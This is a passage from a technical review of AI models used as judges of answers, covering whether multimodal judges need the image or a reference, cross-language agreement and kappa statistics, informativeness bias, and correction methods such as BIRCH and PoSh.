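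When the judges had a reference answer, however, adding the image did not make them less consistent. GPT-4o's standard deviation went from 0.456 to 0.452 and Gemini's from 0.476 to 0.426. This may be because a judge with only a reference varies mainly in how much credit it gives to partly right answers, and the image does little to change that.

Kim and Jung did not report the judge's accuracy in this set-up, which combines an image, a reference answer and a language other than English, the combination this report is about. A judge with both the image and the reference might be more accurate than one with the reference alone, or it might misperceive the image in the same way on every run. Kim and Jung based their advice to withhold the image on tests of judges that had criteria, and they give no evidence that it holds for judges that have a reference instead.

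### Later tests of an image that the judge should ignore

No later study seems to have repeated the four-way comparison with newer judges or in another language. The closest, *It's Not What the Image Shows* (Omar, Jabarin and colleagues, 2026), tested 13 mostly newer models on 200 English sentences. The models had to label how literally each sentence used a phrase such as "kicked the bucket". They were not grading answers and had no reference answer. Each model labelled every sentence with an image that fitted its meaning, with an image of the opposite meaning and with no image. The prompt told the models to ignore any image.

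Adding a fitting image changed 20.5% of the labels, and adding a misleading one changed 19.4%. Part of this may be sensitivity to any change in the prompt, because deleting the instruction to ignore the image changed 11.6% of labels even when the image stayed the same. Fitting images changed 10.0% of GPT-5.2's labels and 14.5% of GPT-4o's, while misleading images changed 9.1% and 12.2%. Both GPT-5.2 figures were still above the 7.7% that changed when the researchers deleted the instruction.

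The images had almost no effect on accuracy. The models agreed with the majority of the human annotators 54.4% of the time with no image, 53.7% with a fitting image and 54.7% with a misleading one. The labels did not follow the images either. When the fitting and misleading images led to different labels, only 37% of the differences were towards the meaning the misleading image showed.

These results suggest another explanation for the loss of accuracy in *KOFFVQA*. Suppose seeing the image makes a judge change some of its yes-or-no verdicts at random. A judge that was right 96% of the time would spoil 24 correct verdicts for every wrong one it corrected, so its accuracy would fall. A judge that was right about half the time would correct roughly as many verdicts as it spoiled, so its accuracy would barely change. Some of the additional errors in *KOFFVQA* may come from such random changes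 rather than from misperceiving the image.

*BrowserArena* (2025), which compares AI agents that carry out tasks on websites, reports a larger loss. GPT-4o chose between two agents, or declared a tie, without a reference answer. It agreed with the human verdict 79% of the time when it read a text record of the agents' actions, and 68% when it also had animated recordings of their screens. With the recordings alone, agreement fell to 48%. The comparison covered only 25 tasks, so the loss from adding the recordings is about three tasks. A sequence of screens is also harder to follow than a single photograph.

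In all three studies, the judge could in principle grade from text alone. Withholding the image does more harm when the judge has neither criteria nor a reference. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) replaced the image with a blank one for such judges, and they became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones in 40 of 44 combinations of judge and test condition. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) suggests that judges may also make little use of an image they are given, which would limit how much it could help or harm their grading.

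### Benchmarks that withhold the image

Several later benchmarks give a text-only judge criteria or a detailed reference. The closest to *KOFFVQA* is *What Users Leave Unsaid* (Choi, Son and colleagues, 2026), also in Korean, which collected 653 picture questions that people had asked on Korean websites. One asks about a worm-like creature in the sea off Jeju Island, and the criteria require the answer to name the species and make clear that it is a snail. The judge, GPT-5 mini, marks each criterion as met, partly met or not met without seeing the image.

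Four people then checked the judge's grades on 250 answers, and Choi and colleagues report a correlation of 0.82 between judge and humans. This shows that a newer judge can apply Korean criteria fairly well, but the check was not very strict. The four people rated how appropriate the judge's grades were instead of grading the answers independently. The researchers also drew equal numbers of answers from each part of the score range, which tends to raise a correlation. Many of the judge's errors came from matching keywords or being lenient with incomplete answers, and seeing the image would not prevent either. Choi and colleagues report no results for a judge that saw the image.

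In *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) give the judge criteria and a reference answer, but no image or video. Their 522 tasks require a viewer to infer something that a picture or clip does not show directly, such as whether a car would fit between two others. The judge, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, solved only 30.5% of the tasks when it took the test, while people solved 93.1%. If it relied on its own view of these scenes when grading, it would often be wrong. This is a stronger reason to withhold the image than the few additional errors in *KOFFVQA*, but it applies less when the judge can easily see the answer, such as whether there is snow on a castle.

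A judge can also do well without the image if the reference covers everything relevant. In *DiffSpot* (2026), systems look for small differences between images of web pages, and a text-only judge compares their answers with a record of what was changed. Three reviewers who could see the images checked 477 of the judge's verdicts, and all three found an error in only 5, or 1.0%. This is closer to a lower bound on the judge's error rate, though *DiffSpot* describes it as an upper bound, because one or two of the three reviewers thought the judge was wrong on about 73 other verdicts.

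### The cost of writing criteria

Kim and Jung's method requires more work than writing a reference answer. Someone has to divide each answer into parts, decide how much each part is worth, check how the judge applies these criteria, and revise them. This work becomes more worthwhile as more systems take the test, because the judge can use the same criteria to grade all of them. But a developer who wants thousands of questions in ten languages needs people who can do this work in all ten.

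Guo and colleagues' figures give some idea of the effort. Annotators wrote 3,466 tasks, each with a question, a reference answer and criteria, and 522 of them passed three rounds of review. Those 522 tasks have only 723 criteria in total. Most of the rejected tasks were removed in the first round, which cut about two-thirds of the original set, mostly because the tasks tested simple perception or had subjective questions or answers rather than because their criteria were faulty.

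Models can write the first draft of the criteria. Choi and colleagues had OpenAI's o4-mini turn answers from the websites into criteria, which native speakers then corrected. The native speakers also removed 37.2% of the 1,040 questions that reached them, some because the question was unclear or the image unsuitable. This may be the most practical way to produce criteria outside English, since it starts from an answer someone has already written, but it still needs reviewers who know the language and the subject.

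*PerceptionRubrics* (Wei, Peng and colleagues, 2026) leaves even more of the work to models. Three models describe each image, criticise one another's descriptions and rewrite them until they agree on one, which a person then checks. Gemini 3 Pro, one of the three, then turns the description into criteria, which people refine. This produced 10,718 criteria for 1,038 images. The researchers discard any image on which the models cannot agree, so the test may leave out images that are hard for models to describe. If all three models make the same mistake, only the human check can catch it.

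Wei and colleagues also address false claims that the criteria do not mention. They collect answers from a range of systems, find the errors and write criteria to catch them. If several systems had wrongly described the castle as snow-covered, one criterion could forbid that description, and a text-only judge could then mark down answers that included it. The judge would still miss a false claim that none of those systems had made, such as a flag on the tower, and developers would have to keep adding criteria as new systems made new mistakes.

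## The view that judges are unreliable across languages

The main evidence for distrusting judges outside English comes from Fu and Liu, who gave five text-only judges the same correct answers in several languages and compared the verdicts. Across five tasks and 25 languages, they report an average Fleiss' kappa of about 0.3 and conclude that language models are not yet reliable for multilingual grading. A later review, *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), cites this figure to argue that a judge's reliability depends on the language.

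If a judge accepts an answer in German and rejects its exact translation in Thai, one of the two verdicts must be wrong, even if no human rater has checked either.

### The same answers in many languages

Fu and Liu used five datasets that already had parallel versions in several languages. They gave the judges the datasets' own reference answers to grade, so a perfect judge would accept all of them. The judges saw no images and had no separate reference answer for comparison.

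| Dataset | What the judge graded | Languages | Answers per language |
|---|---|---|---|
| XQuAD | A short answer to a question about a passage | 11 | 1,191 |
| MGSM | The answer to a maths problem | English and 10 others | 250 |
| WMT23 | A translation from English | 7 | 196 |
| XDailyDialog | The next line of a conversation | 4 | 996 |
| WikiLingua | A summary of an article | 18 | 142 |

The judges were GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen 2.5 72B and Aya Expanse 32B, which its developers trained specifically to work in many languages. They replied "correct" or "incorrect" in one condition and gave a score from 1 to 5 in the other, with a justification of one or two sentences in both. The table below shows the percentage of answers that each judge accepted in the correct/incorrect condition, with Fleiss' kappa in brackets.

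| Judge | XQuAD | MGSM | WMT23 | XDailyDialog | WikiLingua |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya Expanse | 96.9 (0.30) | 56.3 (0.19) | 92.6 (0.13) | 86.9 (0.38) | 89.9 (0.34) |
| Llama 3.3 | 79.0 (0.07) | 64.3 (0.10) | 53.6 (0.15) | 74.5 (0.24) | 59.8 (0.23) |
| Qwen 2.5 | 93.5 (0.36) | 75.9 (0.26) | 92.4 (0.08) | 78.3 (0.31) | 67.7 (0.35) |
| GPT-3.5 | 97.7 (0.14) | 74.5 (0.19) | 94.2 (0.13) | 83.5 (0.21) | 56.1 (0.17) |
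| GPT-4o | 92.0 (0.37) | 85.0 (0.24) | 85.9 (0.17) | 79.9 (0.37) | 65.6 (0.54) |

These kappas average 0.24 and those for the 1-to-5 scores average 0.17, both below the headline figure of 0.3. Fu and Liu suggest that scores are less consistent because the judge has more options. Another reason is that Fleiss' kappa ignores the order of the scores. It treats a 5 in German and a 4 in Thai as a complete disagreement, just like a 5 and a 1. GPT-4o's average score on XQuAD was 4.57, so many of its disagreements there were probably between 4 and 5.

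Fu and Liu then looked for causes. Verdicts in European languages were closest to those in English. On XQuAD, the kappa between English and either Spanish or German ranged from 0.30 to 0.61. Agreement with English was lowest for low-resource languages, and Llama's verdicts on maths answers in Telugu and English had a kappa of only 0.002. Larger models were not reliably more consistent. Versions of Qwen 2.5 with 7 to 72 billion parameters showed no clear trend, and on translations the 14-billion version was more consistent than the largest. Aya's multilingual training did not give it a noticeably higher kappa either.

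The prompt made some difference. When GPT-4o had to explain its scores on XQuAD, its kappa rose from 0.25 to 0.32. Detailed rules for each score did not help, and combining them with explanations lowered kappa to 0.22.

### How lopsided verdicts lower kappa

Every answer in these tests was correct, so most judges accepted far more answers than they rejected, and kappa can mislead when verdicts are this lopsided, as with GPT-3.5 on XQuAD. Fu and Liu do not report raw agreement, but their figures are enough to calculate it. A judge's accuracy here is also the share of answers it accepted, p. Chance agreement is then p² + (1 − p)², and rearranging the formula for kappa gives the observed agreement:

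pₒ = pₑ + κ(1 − pₑ)

| | GPT-3.5 on XQuAD | GPT-4o on WikiLingua |
|---|---|---|
| Share accepted (published) | 97.67% | 65.57% |
| Fleiss' kappa (published) | 0.14 | 0.54 |
| Chance agreement (calculated) | 95.4% | 54.8% |
| Observed agreement (calculated) | 96.1% | 79.3% |

GPT-4o has the highest kappa in the study, 0.54, yet its verdicts in two languages conflict on about 21 summaries in 100. GPT-3.5 has one of the lower kappas, but its verdicts conflict on about 4 answers in 100.

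The same effect occurs with human raters. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* describes two examiners who agreed on 53 of 60 eyes, 52 of them "yes" and one "no", which gave a kappa of 0.18. If those agreements had been split evenly between "yes" and "no", kappa would have been 0.77. According to *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, the effect becomes noticeable once one verdict accounts for more than about 60% of cases. In 21 of Fu and Liu's 25 yes/no tests, the judge accepted more than 60% of the answers.

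In these tests, kappa mainly reflects whether a judge rejects the same answers in every language. GPT-3.5 rejected 2.33% of the XQuAD answers. Its kappa would have been 1 if it had rejected the same 28 answers in all 11 languages, and close to 0 if the same number of rejections had been scattered at random, even though it would have made the same number of mistakes in both cases.

On Fu and Liu's data, a perfect judge would accept every answer, so chance agreement would be 100% and kappa would be undefined, because the formula would divide zero by zero. *The development and evaluation of the Patient-Controlled Admission Fidelity Checklist* reports the same problem with eight people who checked the same medical records. They agreed completely on five items in one part of the checklist, which left kappa undefined, and on another item they had 97% agreement but a kappa of 0.027. Fu and Liu describe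 their judges' kappas as far from the ideal value of 1, but a judge could reach 1 on their data only by making the same mistakes in every language.

*Measuring agreement among several raters* (2023) summarises a dispute among statisticians over whether the fault lies with kappa. Kilem Gwet objects that kappa estimates chance agreement from all the ratings, as if the raters had made every one of them at random. Helena Kraemer and colleagues reply that high reliability is hard to show with any measure when the cases are all alike. On Kraemer's view, a test like Fu and Liu's needs more wrong answers. Using a different measure, such as PABAK, would also help. PABAK fixes chance agreement at 50% when there are two possible verdicts, which would give GPT-3.5 a score of 0.92 on XQuAD and GPT-4o a score of 0.59 on WikiLingua. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) reports raw agreement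 and PABAK instead of Cohen's kappa because its test sets are lopsided.

### How often the verdicts conflict

The same calculation for all 25 yes/no tests gives the following percentages of raw agreement between languages.

| Judge | XQuAD | MGSM | WMT23 | XDailyDialog | WikiLingua |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya Expanse | 96 | 60 | 88 | 86 | 88 |
| Llama 3.3 | 69 | 59 | 58 | 71 | 63 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 92 | 73 | 87 | 77 | 72 |
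| GPT-3.5 | 96 | 69 | 90 | 78 | 59 |
| GPT-4o | 91 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 79 |

On average, verdicts in two languages agree on about 78% of correct answers and conflict on roughly 22%. This is less alarming than you would expect from a kappa of 0.24, but it is still too much conflict for a developer who wants to compare a system's accuracy in Czech with its accuracy in Telugu. GPT-4o's agreement is close to 80% on four of the five tasks, although its kappa on those tasks ranges from 0.17 to 0.54. Most of that variation in kappa comes from differences in how many answers GPT-4o accepted.

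Accuracy was also well below 100% on several tasks. On maths, even the best judge, GPT-4o, rejected 15% of correct answers, and Aya rejected 44%. Chance agreement for Llama on maths was only about 54%, so lopsided verdicts cannot explain its near-zero kappa between Telugu and English. Either its rejections in the two languages were almost unrelated or it rejected far more answers in one language than in the other, and both would be serious faults in a judge.

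On raw agreement, however, Aya has the highest average, at 84%, and it also accepted the most answers. Its multilingual training may have helped, or it may be lenient. A test without wrong answers cannot distinguish these explanations.

Some of the conflicts may not be judge errors. A maths answer means the same in every language, but a reference translation into Hebrew may be better or worse than the one into Czech, and an accurate judge should then grade the two differently. Summaries and lines of dialogue are also harder to grade as right or wrong than numbers or names. Fu and Liu did not have human raters grade these texts, so nobody knows how many of the rejected summaries a careful reader would also have rejected. The results on XQuAD and MGSM are the most reliable because the answers are short and factual.

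### What happens with wrong answers

Fu and Liu's test contains only correct answers because, they explain, wrong answers with the same content in many languages are hard to obtain. A judge that accepted everything would therefore be 100% accurate on it.

*Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) shows how much such a test can miss, though on a different task. It had 14 models judge feedback on 366 faulty Python programs written by school students. The task involved no images and only one answer language. Most of the judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Overall accuracy still looked high because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected the most invalid feedback, 53.5%, but would have ranked last on a test with only valid feedback because it accepted the least of it, 83.8%.

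The same may apply to GPT-4o, which accepted fewer XQuAD answers than GPT-3.5 did. Fu and Liu suggest that GPT-4o applies stricter standards. If so, it might catch more wrong answers, but their data cannot show whether it does.

Strictness can also vary with the language. In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (Zhou, Resck and colleagues, 2026), four text-only judges graded professionally translated pairs of better and worse responses in 23 languages. They scored each response from 1 to 5 without a reference answer. For the same content, average scores differed by 0.4 to 0.5 points between the most and least generously graded languages. Hindi and Hebrew received some of the highest scores, and Italian, French and Spanish some of the lowest. Two newer judges showed the same pattern, with gaps of 0.55 to 0.63 points for GPT-4.1 mini and 0.71 to 1.28 for Qwen3 32B.

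Zhou and colleagues found that scores tended to be higher where the model was less certain, although one might expect judges to mark low-resource languages down. Uncertainty did not explain the whole difference. The judges' instructions were also in the language of the response, which may have caused some of the shift. The review of multilingual judging describes a similar result from Hada and colleagues, who compared GPT-4 with human raters in nine languages. GPT-4 tended to give higher scores when the humans disagreed, most of all in lower-resource languages and non-Latin scripts.

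This kind of leniency looks like accuracy when a test contains only correct answers, because a judge that is too generous in Hindi would accept more of the Hindi answers and appear better at Hindi than at French. Pairwise grading also hides the problem, because both responses are in the same language and benefit equally. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, evaluators could pick the better response more than 90% of the time in every language while scoring some languages more generously than others. With one pass mark for all languages, GPT-4.1 mini's acceptance rates differed by up to 19.6 percentage points between languages, and Qwen3's by up to 32.7. Separate corrections for each language reduced such gaps by 60.9% on average.

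*When Languages Disagree* (Fu and Lu, 2026), a follow-up to the original study, does include wrong answers. Each question was paired with its correct answer or an incorrect one with equal probability, so guessing would have been right half the time. The judges saw only text and had no reference answer. The table shows how often they were right on XCOPA, which tests cause and effect in 11 languages, including Quechua and Haitian Creole, and on XStoryCloze, which tests whether an ending fits a story.

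| Judge | XCOPA | XStoryCloze |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ 7B | 53.7% | 68.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 58.6% | 71.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 58.6% | 74.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 82.8% | 94.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 85.5% | 92.5% |

The small judges did little better than guessing on XCOPA, while GPT-4.1 and Claude did much better on both tests. The models differed in more than size, but these results suggest that stronger models are better at judging across languages.

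The kappas in this study are harder to interpret. Fu and Lu report 0.29 for GPT-4.1 on XStoryCloze. If a judge is wrong on only 5.4% of answers, its verdicts in two languages can conflict on at most 10.8% of them on average. If right and wrong answers are equally common, chance agreement is about 50%, so kappa should be at least 0.78. The reported 0.29 therefore cannot measure agreement on balanced verdicts. It may instead measure agreement on whether the judge was right in each language, and those ratings would again be lopsided.

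A reference answer does not guarantee high accuracy on wrong answers either. *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (2026) used M-Prometheus 14B, a text-only judge, and gave it one reference answer in the language of the response and another in English. Its balanced accuracy was 77.4% on 1,440 responses to exam questions. Balanced accuracy averages the share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected, so a judge that accepts everything gets 50%. M-Prometheus was the weaker of the two judges in *CUS-QA*, so a stronger model might use the same references better.

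### Whether voting helps

Fu and Liu propose an ensemble in which Llama, Qwen and Aya all grade each answer and the majority verdict counts. They compare its kappa with that of the least consistent of the three judges, since a developer might unknowingly choose that one. The ensemble raised the yes/no kappa from 0.07 to 0.32 on XQuAD and from 0.23 to 0.42 on WikiLingua.

Comparing the ensemble with its worst judge overstates its benefit. Across the five tasks and both conditions, the ensemble beat its most consistent member in only 2 of 10 cases, both in the yes/no condition. Its average kappa was 0.29 for yes/no verdicts and 0.20 for scores, against 0.27 and 0.21 for Qwen alone. Using only Qwen would have given almost the same consistency with a third of the grading. Fu and Liu give no accuracy figures for the ensemble, so the gain in kappa may not mean more accurate verdicts.

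Voting works best when the judges make different mistakes. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 between votes in juries made up of a single Qwen3 model, so a majority vote could correct almost nothing. Three models from different developers should do better, but they can still share a bias. Jain and colleagues found that a majority vote of their 14 judges rejected only 19.2% of the invalid feedback. Requiring only four judges to reject it raised this to 30.9%.

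Another option is to have one judge grade translations of the same answer and vote across languages. Fu and Lu tried this with Qwen 2.5 7B, and accuracy on XCOPA fell from 58.6% to 49.0%. In their own method, the judge receives its conflicting verdicts and the reasons for them, then grades again. This raised accuracy to 63.4% for Qwen and from 82.8% to 85.4% for GPT-4.1, but it required many more calls to the model. After three rounds, Qwen's verdicts kept becoming more consistent, but its accuracy began to fall.

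### Judges with a reference answer or an image

Fu and Liu's method cannot test a judge that has a reference answer, because the candidate answer and the reference would be the same text. Llama 3.3 70B was the least consistent of their judges on average, and without a reference it accepted only 64% of the correct maths answers. When it had a reference, in *CUS-QA*, it agreed with native speakers at a kappa of roughly 0.8 on picture questions in Czech, Slovak and Ukrainian. The languages and tasks differ, so the reference may not account for the whole gap. But without a reference, a judge of maths answers has to solve the problem itself, even in Telugu or Swahili.

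The study also does not show what happens when the judge sees an image. A judge might mistake a blue door for a green one in every language, which would make its verdicts wrong but consistent. It might also read the image correctly but misunderstand the Telugu answer. Only multilingual tests with images can show how common each kind of error is.

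## Whether the judge uses the image and sees it correctly

A judge that sees the image can still accept the snow answer about the castle. It may misread the photograph, mistaking pale stone for snow, for instance. It may also see correctly that the scene is in summer and accept the answer anyway, because the text names the right king and reads well. A model with better vision would misread fewer photographs, but a judge that grades from the text needs a different prompt or procedure.

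Most of the evidence on these failures comes from English.

### Misreading the image or grading from the text

In *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*, Park, Choi and colleagues (2026) measured the two failures separately. They altered a visual detail in each correct answer, such as the colour, number or position of objects, but kept the reasoning intact. The judge saw the image but no reference answer, and it made an error if it did not prefer the correct version. After each error, the researchers asked the same model a direct question about the image. They counted the error as a misreading if the model could not answer, and otherwise concluded that the judge had seen the image correctly but graded from the text.

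| Judge | Misread the image | Saw it correctly but graded from the text | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 14.0% | 16.4% | 30.5% |
| Flex-Judge-VL-7B | 9.4% | 14.1% | 23.5% |
| Flex-Judge-VL-7B after further training | 6.7% | 7.6% | 14.3% |

More than half of the errors came from judges that could correctly answer the direct question about the image. Some of these errors may still be misreadings, because a model can guess the right answer. When the researchers put errors in both the reasoning and the visible details, the untrained judges picked the correct version more than 80% of the time. Their accuracy was over 10 percentage points lower when only the visible details were wrong.

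The further training, on about 3,000 examples of such altered answers, nearly halved the errors that came from grading by the text but reduced misreadings by less than a third. All of these judges are small, so larger models may make fewer of these errors.

### How much the image improves the verdicts

*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, by Zou and colleagues, defines image reliance as a judge's accuracy with the image minus its accuracy without it. Accuracy means agreement with human preferences. The judges chose the better of two English answers without a reference answer. They judged 7,756 pairs from the benchmark that Chen and colleagues built in 2024 and the 1,247 pairs in VL-RewardBench, which were chosen to be difficult.

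| Judge | Chen and colleagues' pairs, with image | Without image | Image reliance | Image reliance on VL-RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 66.5% | 65.5% | 1.0 | 3.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66.9% | 64.9% | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 90B | 65.3% | 62.5% | 2.8 | 4.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 56.2% | 53.3% | 2.9 | 2.1 |
| LLaVA-1.6 34B | 59.0% | 60.0% | −1.0 | 2.5 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 8B | 65.4% | 65.5% | −0.1 | 1.9 |

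The image added less than 3 points on Chen and colleagues' pairs and less than 5 on VL-RewardBench. Zou and colleagues conclude that judges are nearly blind to images.

That conclusion is too strong, because low image reliance can have other causes. Seeing the image might change as many verdicts from right to wrong as from wrong to right, which would leave the judge's accuracy the same. This seems to have happened in Omar and colleagues' test. The image also cannot help much if the text alone usually shows which answer is better. In about 68% of Chen and colleagues' pairs, people preferred the more informative answer, so a judge that always picked that answer would be right about 68% of the time without seeing any image. None of the eight judges that Zou and colleagues tested were right that often, even with the image.

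Seeing the image helped more in Chen and colleagues' tests, where it made GPT-4V's scores for single answers correlate much more closely with people's. How much a judge relies on the image therefore depends on the test as well as the judge. Reliance was higher in the pairs where people preferred the less informative answer, because the image matters more in those pairs.

### The preference for the more informative answer

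Zou and colleagues call an answer more informative if it adds more explanations, facts, context or examples to a minimal reply. They had GPT-4o judge from the text alone which answer in each pair was more informative. On 100 pairs from each benchmark, it agreed with human annotators 91% and 94% of the time.

Informativeness bias is the judge's accuracy when people preferred the more informative answer, minus its accuracy when they preferred the less informative one. An unbiased judge would score close to zero. The table gives the results on Chen and colleagues' pairs.

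| Judge | Accuracy when the more informative answer is better | Accuracy when it is worse | Informativeness bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.3% | 26.3% | 59.0 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 90B | 82.2% | 29.3% | 52.9 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 8B | 80.4% | 33.3% | 47.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79.9% | 39.3% | 40.6 |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 68.6% | 39.1% | 29.5 |

According to the study's main text, the bias was above 50 points for every judge except Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose bias was above 30 on both benchmarks. But the detailed results also show figures below 50 for LLaVA-OneVision and Phi-4.

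When the more informative answer was worse, GPT-4o still chose it about three-quarters of the time. Its overall accuracy was 66.5% because such pairs are a minority. If they made up half the pairs, its accuracy would be only about 56%, barely better than guessing. Removing the image increased the bias toward more informative answers by up to 18.6 points, so the judges were making some use of the image.

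In one published example, a judge model compared two answers to a question about the name of a park in a photograph. The first was that the photograph does not show the name. The second gave a name supposedly inscribed on a bench, but there is no such inscription. Human annotators preferred the first answer, whereas the judge chose the second. When asked the question directly, the same model replied that it could not tell the name from the image.

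In the castle example, a judge with this bias might prefer the answer that names the wrong king to "Nechal ho postavit Karel IV.", because the wrong answer also gives a century and describes the king.

More informative answers are usually longer, so the judges might just prefer longer answers. To test this, Zou and colleagues had GPT-4o lengthen the shorter answer in each pair by repetition or wordier phrasing, without adding information. They kept only the pairs whose answers then differed by at most five words in length. The bias fell from 59.0 to 44.6 points for GPT-4o and from 40.6 to 33.7 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Length therefore accounts for part of the bias but probably not all of it. Padding also makes an answer read worse, so some of the remaining bias may be a dislike of padding.

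Another limitation is that people sometimes prefer a short answer for reasons other than correctness, such as its directness. The measure assumes that correctness decided all these cases. Zou and colleagues did correct human labels they considered mistaken, but this makes the results depend partly on their own judgement.

### Wrong answers with a plausible explanation

*A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, by Cai and colleagues, tests how much the text sways judges when they grade single answers instead of pairs. Fourteen judges, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, saw the image but no reference answer. They graded the same answers with and without an explanation written by GPT-5.4 mini. The questions concerned medical images, charts and pictures that often lead models to describe things that are not there.

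Without an explanation, the judges rejected an average of only 42.4% of the wrong answers. With an ordinary explanation they rejected 29.7%, and adding persuasive techniques made almost no further difference. The judges also rejected fewer right answers, so their overall accuracy fell by less than 2 points. They became more willing to accept both right and wrong answers, but were not clearly worse at telling them apart. Two of the newer judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, instead rejected more wrong answers when they had explanations.

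Many of these questions were hard for the judges themselves, so misreading may explain much of the low rejection rate. But on a separate set of easy questions, the judges answered 93.2% correctly when asked directly, yet accepted 16% of deliberately wrong answers. Misunderstanding the question or image could explain accepting at most 6.8% of the wrong answers, so the judges accepted at least 9 in every 100 despite being able to answer the question. When the wrong answers came with persuasive explanations, the judges accepted 23%, which raises that minimum to about 16 in 100.

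Telling ten of the judges to answer the question themselves before grading increased their rejection of wrong answers by 13%, and telling them to grade conservatively increased it by 25%. The effect varied between judges, and one rejected slightly fewer wrong answers under the conservative instruction.

### Correcting the candidate answers before comparing them

Zou and colleagues first tried having the judge answer the question itself and use its own reply as a reference answer. This worked for the park bench, where the judge wrote that no sign gave the park's name and then rejected the invented inscription. But in another case it rejected an answer for correctly describing the position of a sign that its own reply had not mentioned. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 26.3% to 31.8% when the more informative answer was worse, but fell from 85.3% to 80.7% when the more informative answer was better.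 Its overall accuracy fell slightly, from 66.5% to 65.1%.

Their solution, BIRCH, makes the reference cover whatever the candidate answers mention.

1. The judge checks each candidate answer against the image, corrects errors and removes or qualifies claims that the image does not support.
2. It merges the corrected answers into one text, which Zou and colleagues call an anchor.
3. It compares the original candidate answers with the anchor and chooses the better one.

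In BIRCH's example, a candidate answer identifies an aircraft as a Boeing 747. The anchor changes this to "a commercial airliner" and adds that the image does not confirm the exact model. The judge corrects and merges in a single call, so BIRCH takes two calls instead of one and roughly doubles the time.

| Judge | Overall accuracy, before and after | Accuracy when the more informative answer is worse, before and after | Informativeness bias, before and after |
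|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 66.5% → 75.8% | 26.3% → 45.3% | 59.0 → 44.8 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 90B | 65.3% → 75.1% | 29.3% → 50.7% | 52.9 → 35.9 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 8B | 65.4% → 71.2% | 33.3% → 46.2% | 47.1 → 36.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66.9% → 73.4% | 39.3% → 52.0% | 40.6 → 31.4 |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 59.2% → 63.1% | 39.1% → 44.4% | 29.5 → 27.5 |

All eight judges improved on both benchmarks, by 2.6 to 9.8 points. But even with BIRCH, none of the judges in the table did much better than chance when the more informative answer was worse. In one failure, the anchor kept a figure of 5.2 million instead of the correct 5,200 million. The judge may have read or reasoned poorly, or the more informative answer may have influenced it while it wrote the anchor. In another case, the anchor was correct, but the judge still chose the more informative answer.

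A human reference answer such as "Karel IV." does not depend on what the judge can see, but it cannot show that the claim about snow is false. An anchor for the snow answer would include the season, because the candidate answer mentions it, and a judge that saw the photograph correctly would change winter to summer.

The anchor is riskier for the founder's name. The image does not show who built the castle, so a judge that does not recognise it might replace "Charles IV" with a statement that the founder cannot be confirmed from the photograph. It would then penalise a correct answer for including the name. BIRCH suits claims that anyone can check by looking at the image, while the regional questions in *CUS-QA* need a human reference. A judge could use the reference when it writes the anchor, but Zou and colleagues did not test this.

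### The image, the reference or both

*PoSh* (Ananthram, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2025) makes the comparison missing from the Korean and medical studies. GPT-4o and GPT-5 scored detailed English descriptions of images when given the image, a human reference description, or both. Some of the images showed paintings, drawings and sculptures in the US National Gallery of Art, for which experts had written references averaging 251 words. Art history students made 600 judgements comparing pairs of the scored descriptions of these works for mistakes, omissions and overall quality. The other images were photographs from the web, with 5,599 human judgements of their descriptions.

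The table shows how well the difference between the judge's two scores correlated with the students' preferences. The last column shows how often the judge matched the human verdict on the photographs, including ties.

| Judge | What the judge received | Mistakes | Omissions | Overall quality | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Image | 0.469 | 0.338 | 0.477 | 53.6% |
| GPT-4o | Reference | 0.324 | 0.277 | 0.388 | 56.7% |
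| GPT-4o | Both | 0.484 | 0.380 | 0.510 | 55.4% |
| GPT-5 | Image | 0.584 | 0.454 | 0.593 | 56.9% |
| GPT-5 | Reference | 0.511 | 0.421 | 0.540 | 59.1% |
| GPT-5 | Both | 0.604 | 0.477 | 0.602 | 62.1% |

On artworks, the image was more useful than the reference, and having both gave the highest correlations. Adding the image to the reference raised GPT-4o's correlation on mistakes from 0.324 to 0.484. Adding the reference to the image made much less difference, and GPT-5's gain of 0.02 on mistakes could be due to chance. But GPT-4o agreed with the students on which description had fewer mistakes less often with both (58.5%) than with the image alone (63.2%).

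On photographs, the reference was more useful than the image. Many of these photographs show fewer than two objects, so a written description can cover most of what a candidate answer might mention. GPT-5 again did best with both the image and the reference.

These results differ from those of Yim and colleagues, whose judges did much worse when photographs replaced the doctors' reference answers. A diagnosis depends on medical knowledge, while the descriptions of artworks were meant to cover only what is visible. A question about who founded a castle is more like a diagnosis because it also takes knowledge beyond the image, while a claim about snow is more like the descriptions.

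The image was not necessary for finding omissions. The researchers' own method, PoSh, splits the reference and the candidate description into objects, attributes and relations, then has a text-only model check whether each part of one appears in the other. Its correlation with the students was 0.581 on omissions, higher than GPT-5's when it had both the image and the reference, but 0.519 on mistakes, where GPT-5 did better. The students judged omissions against the reference, which favours a method that compares texts.

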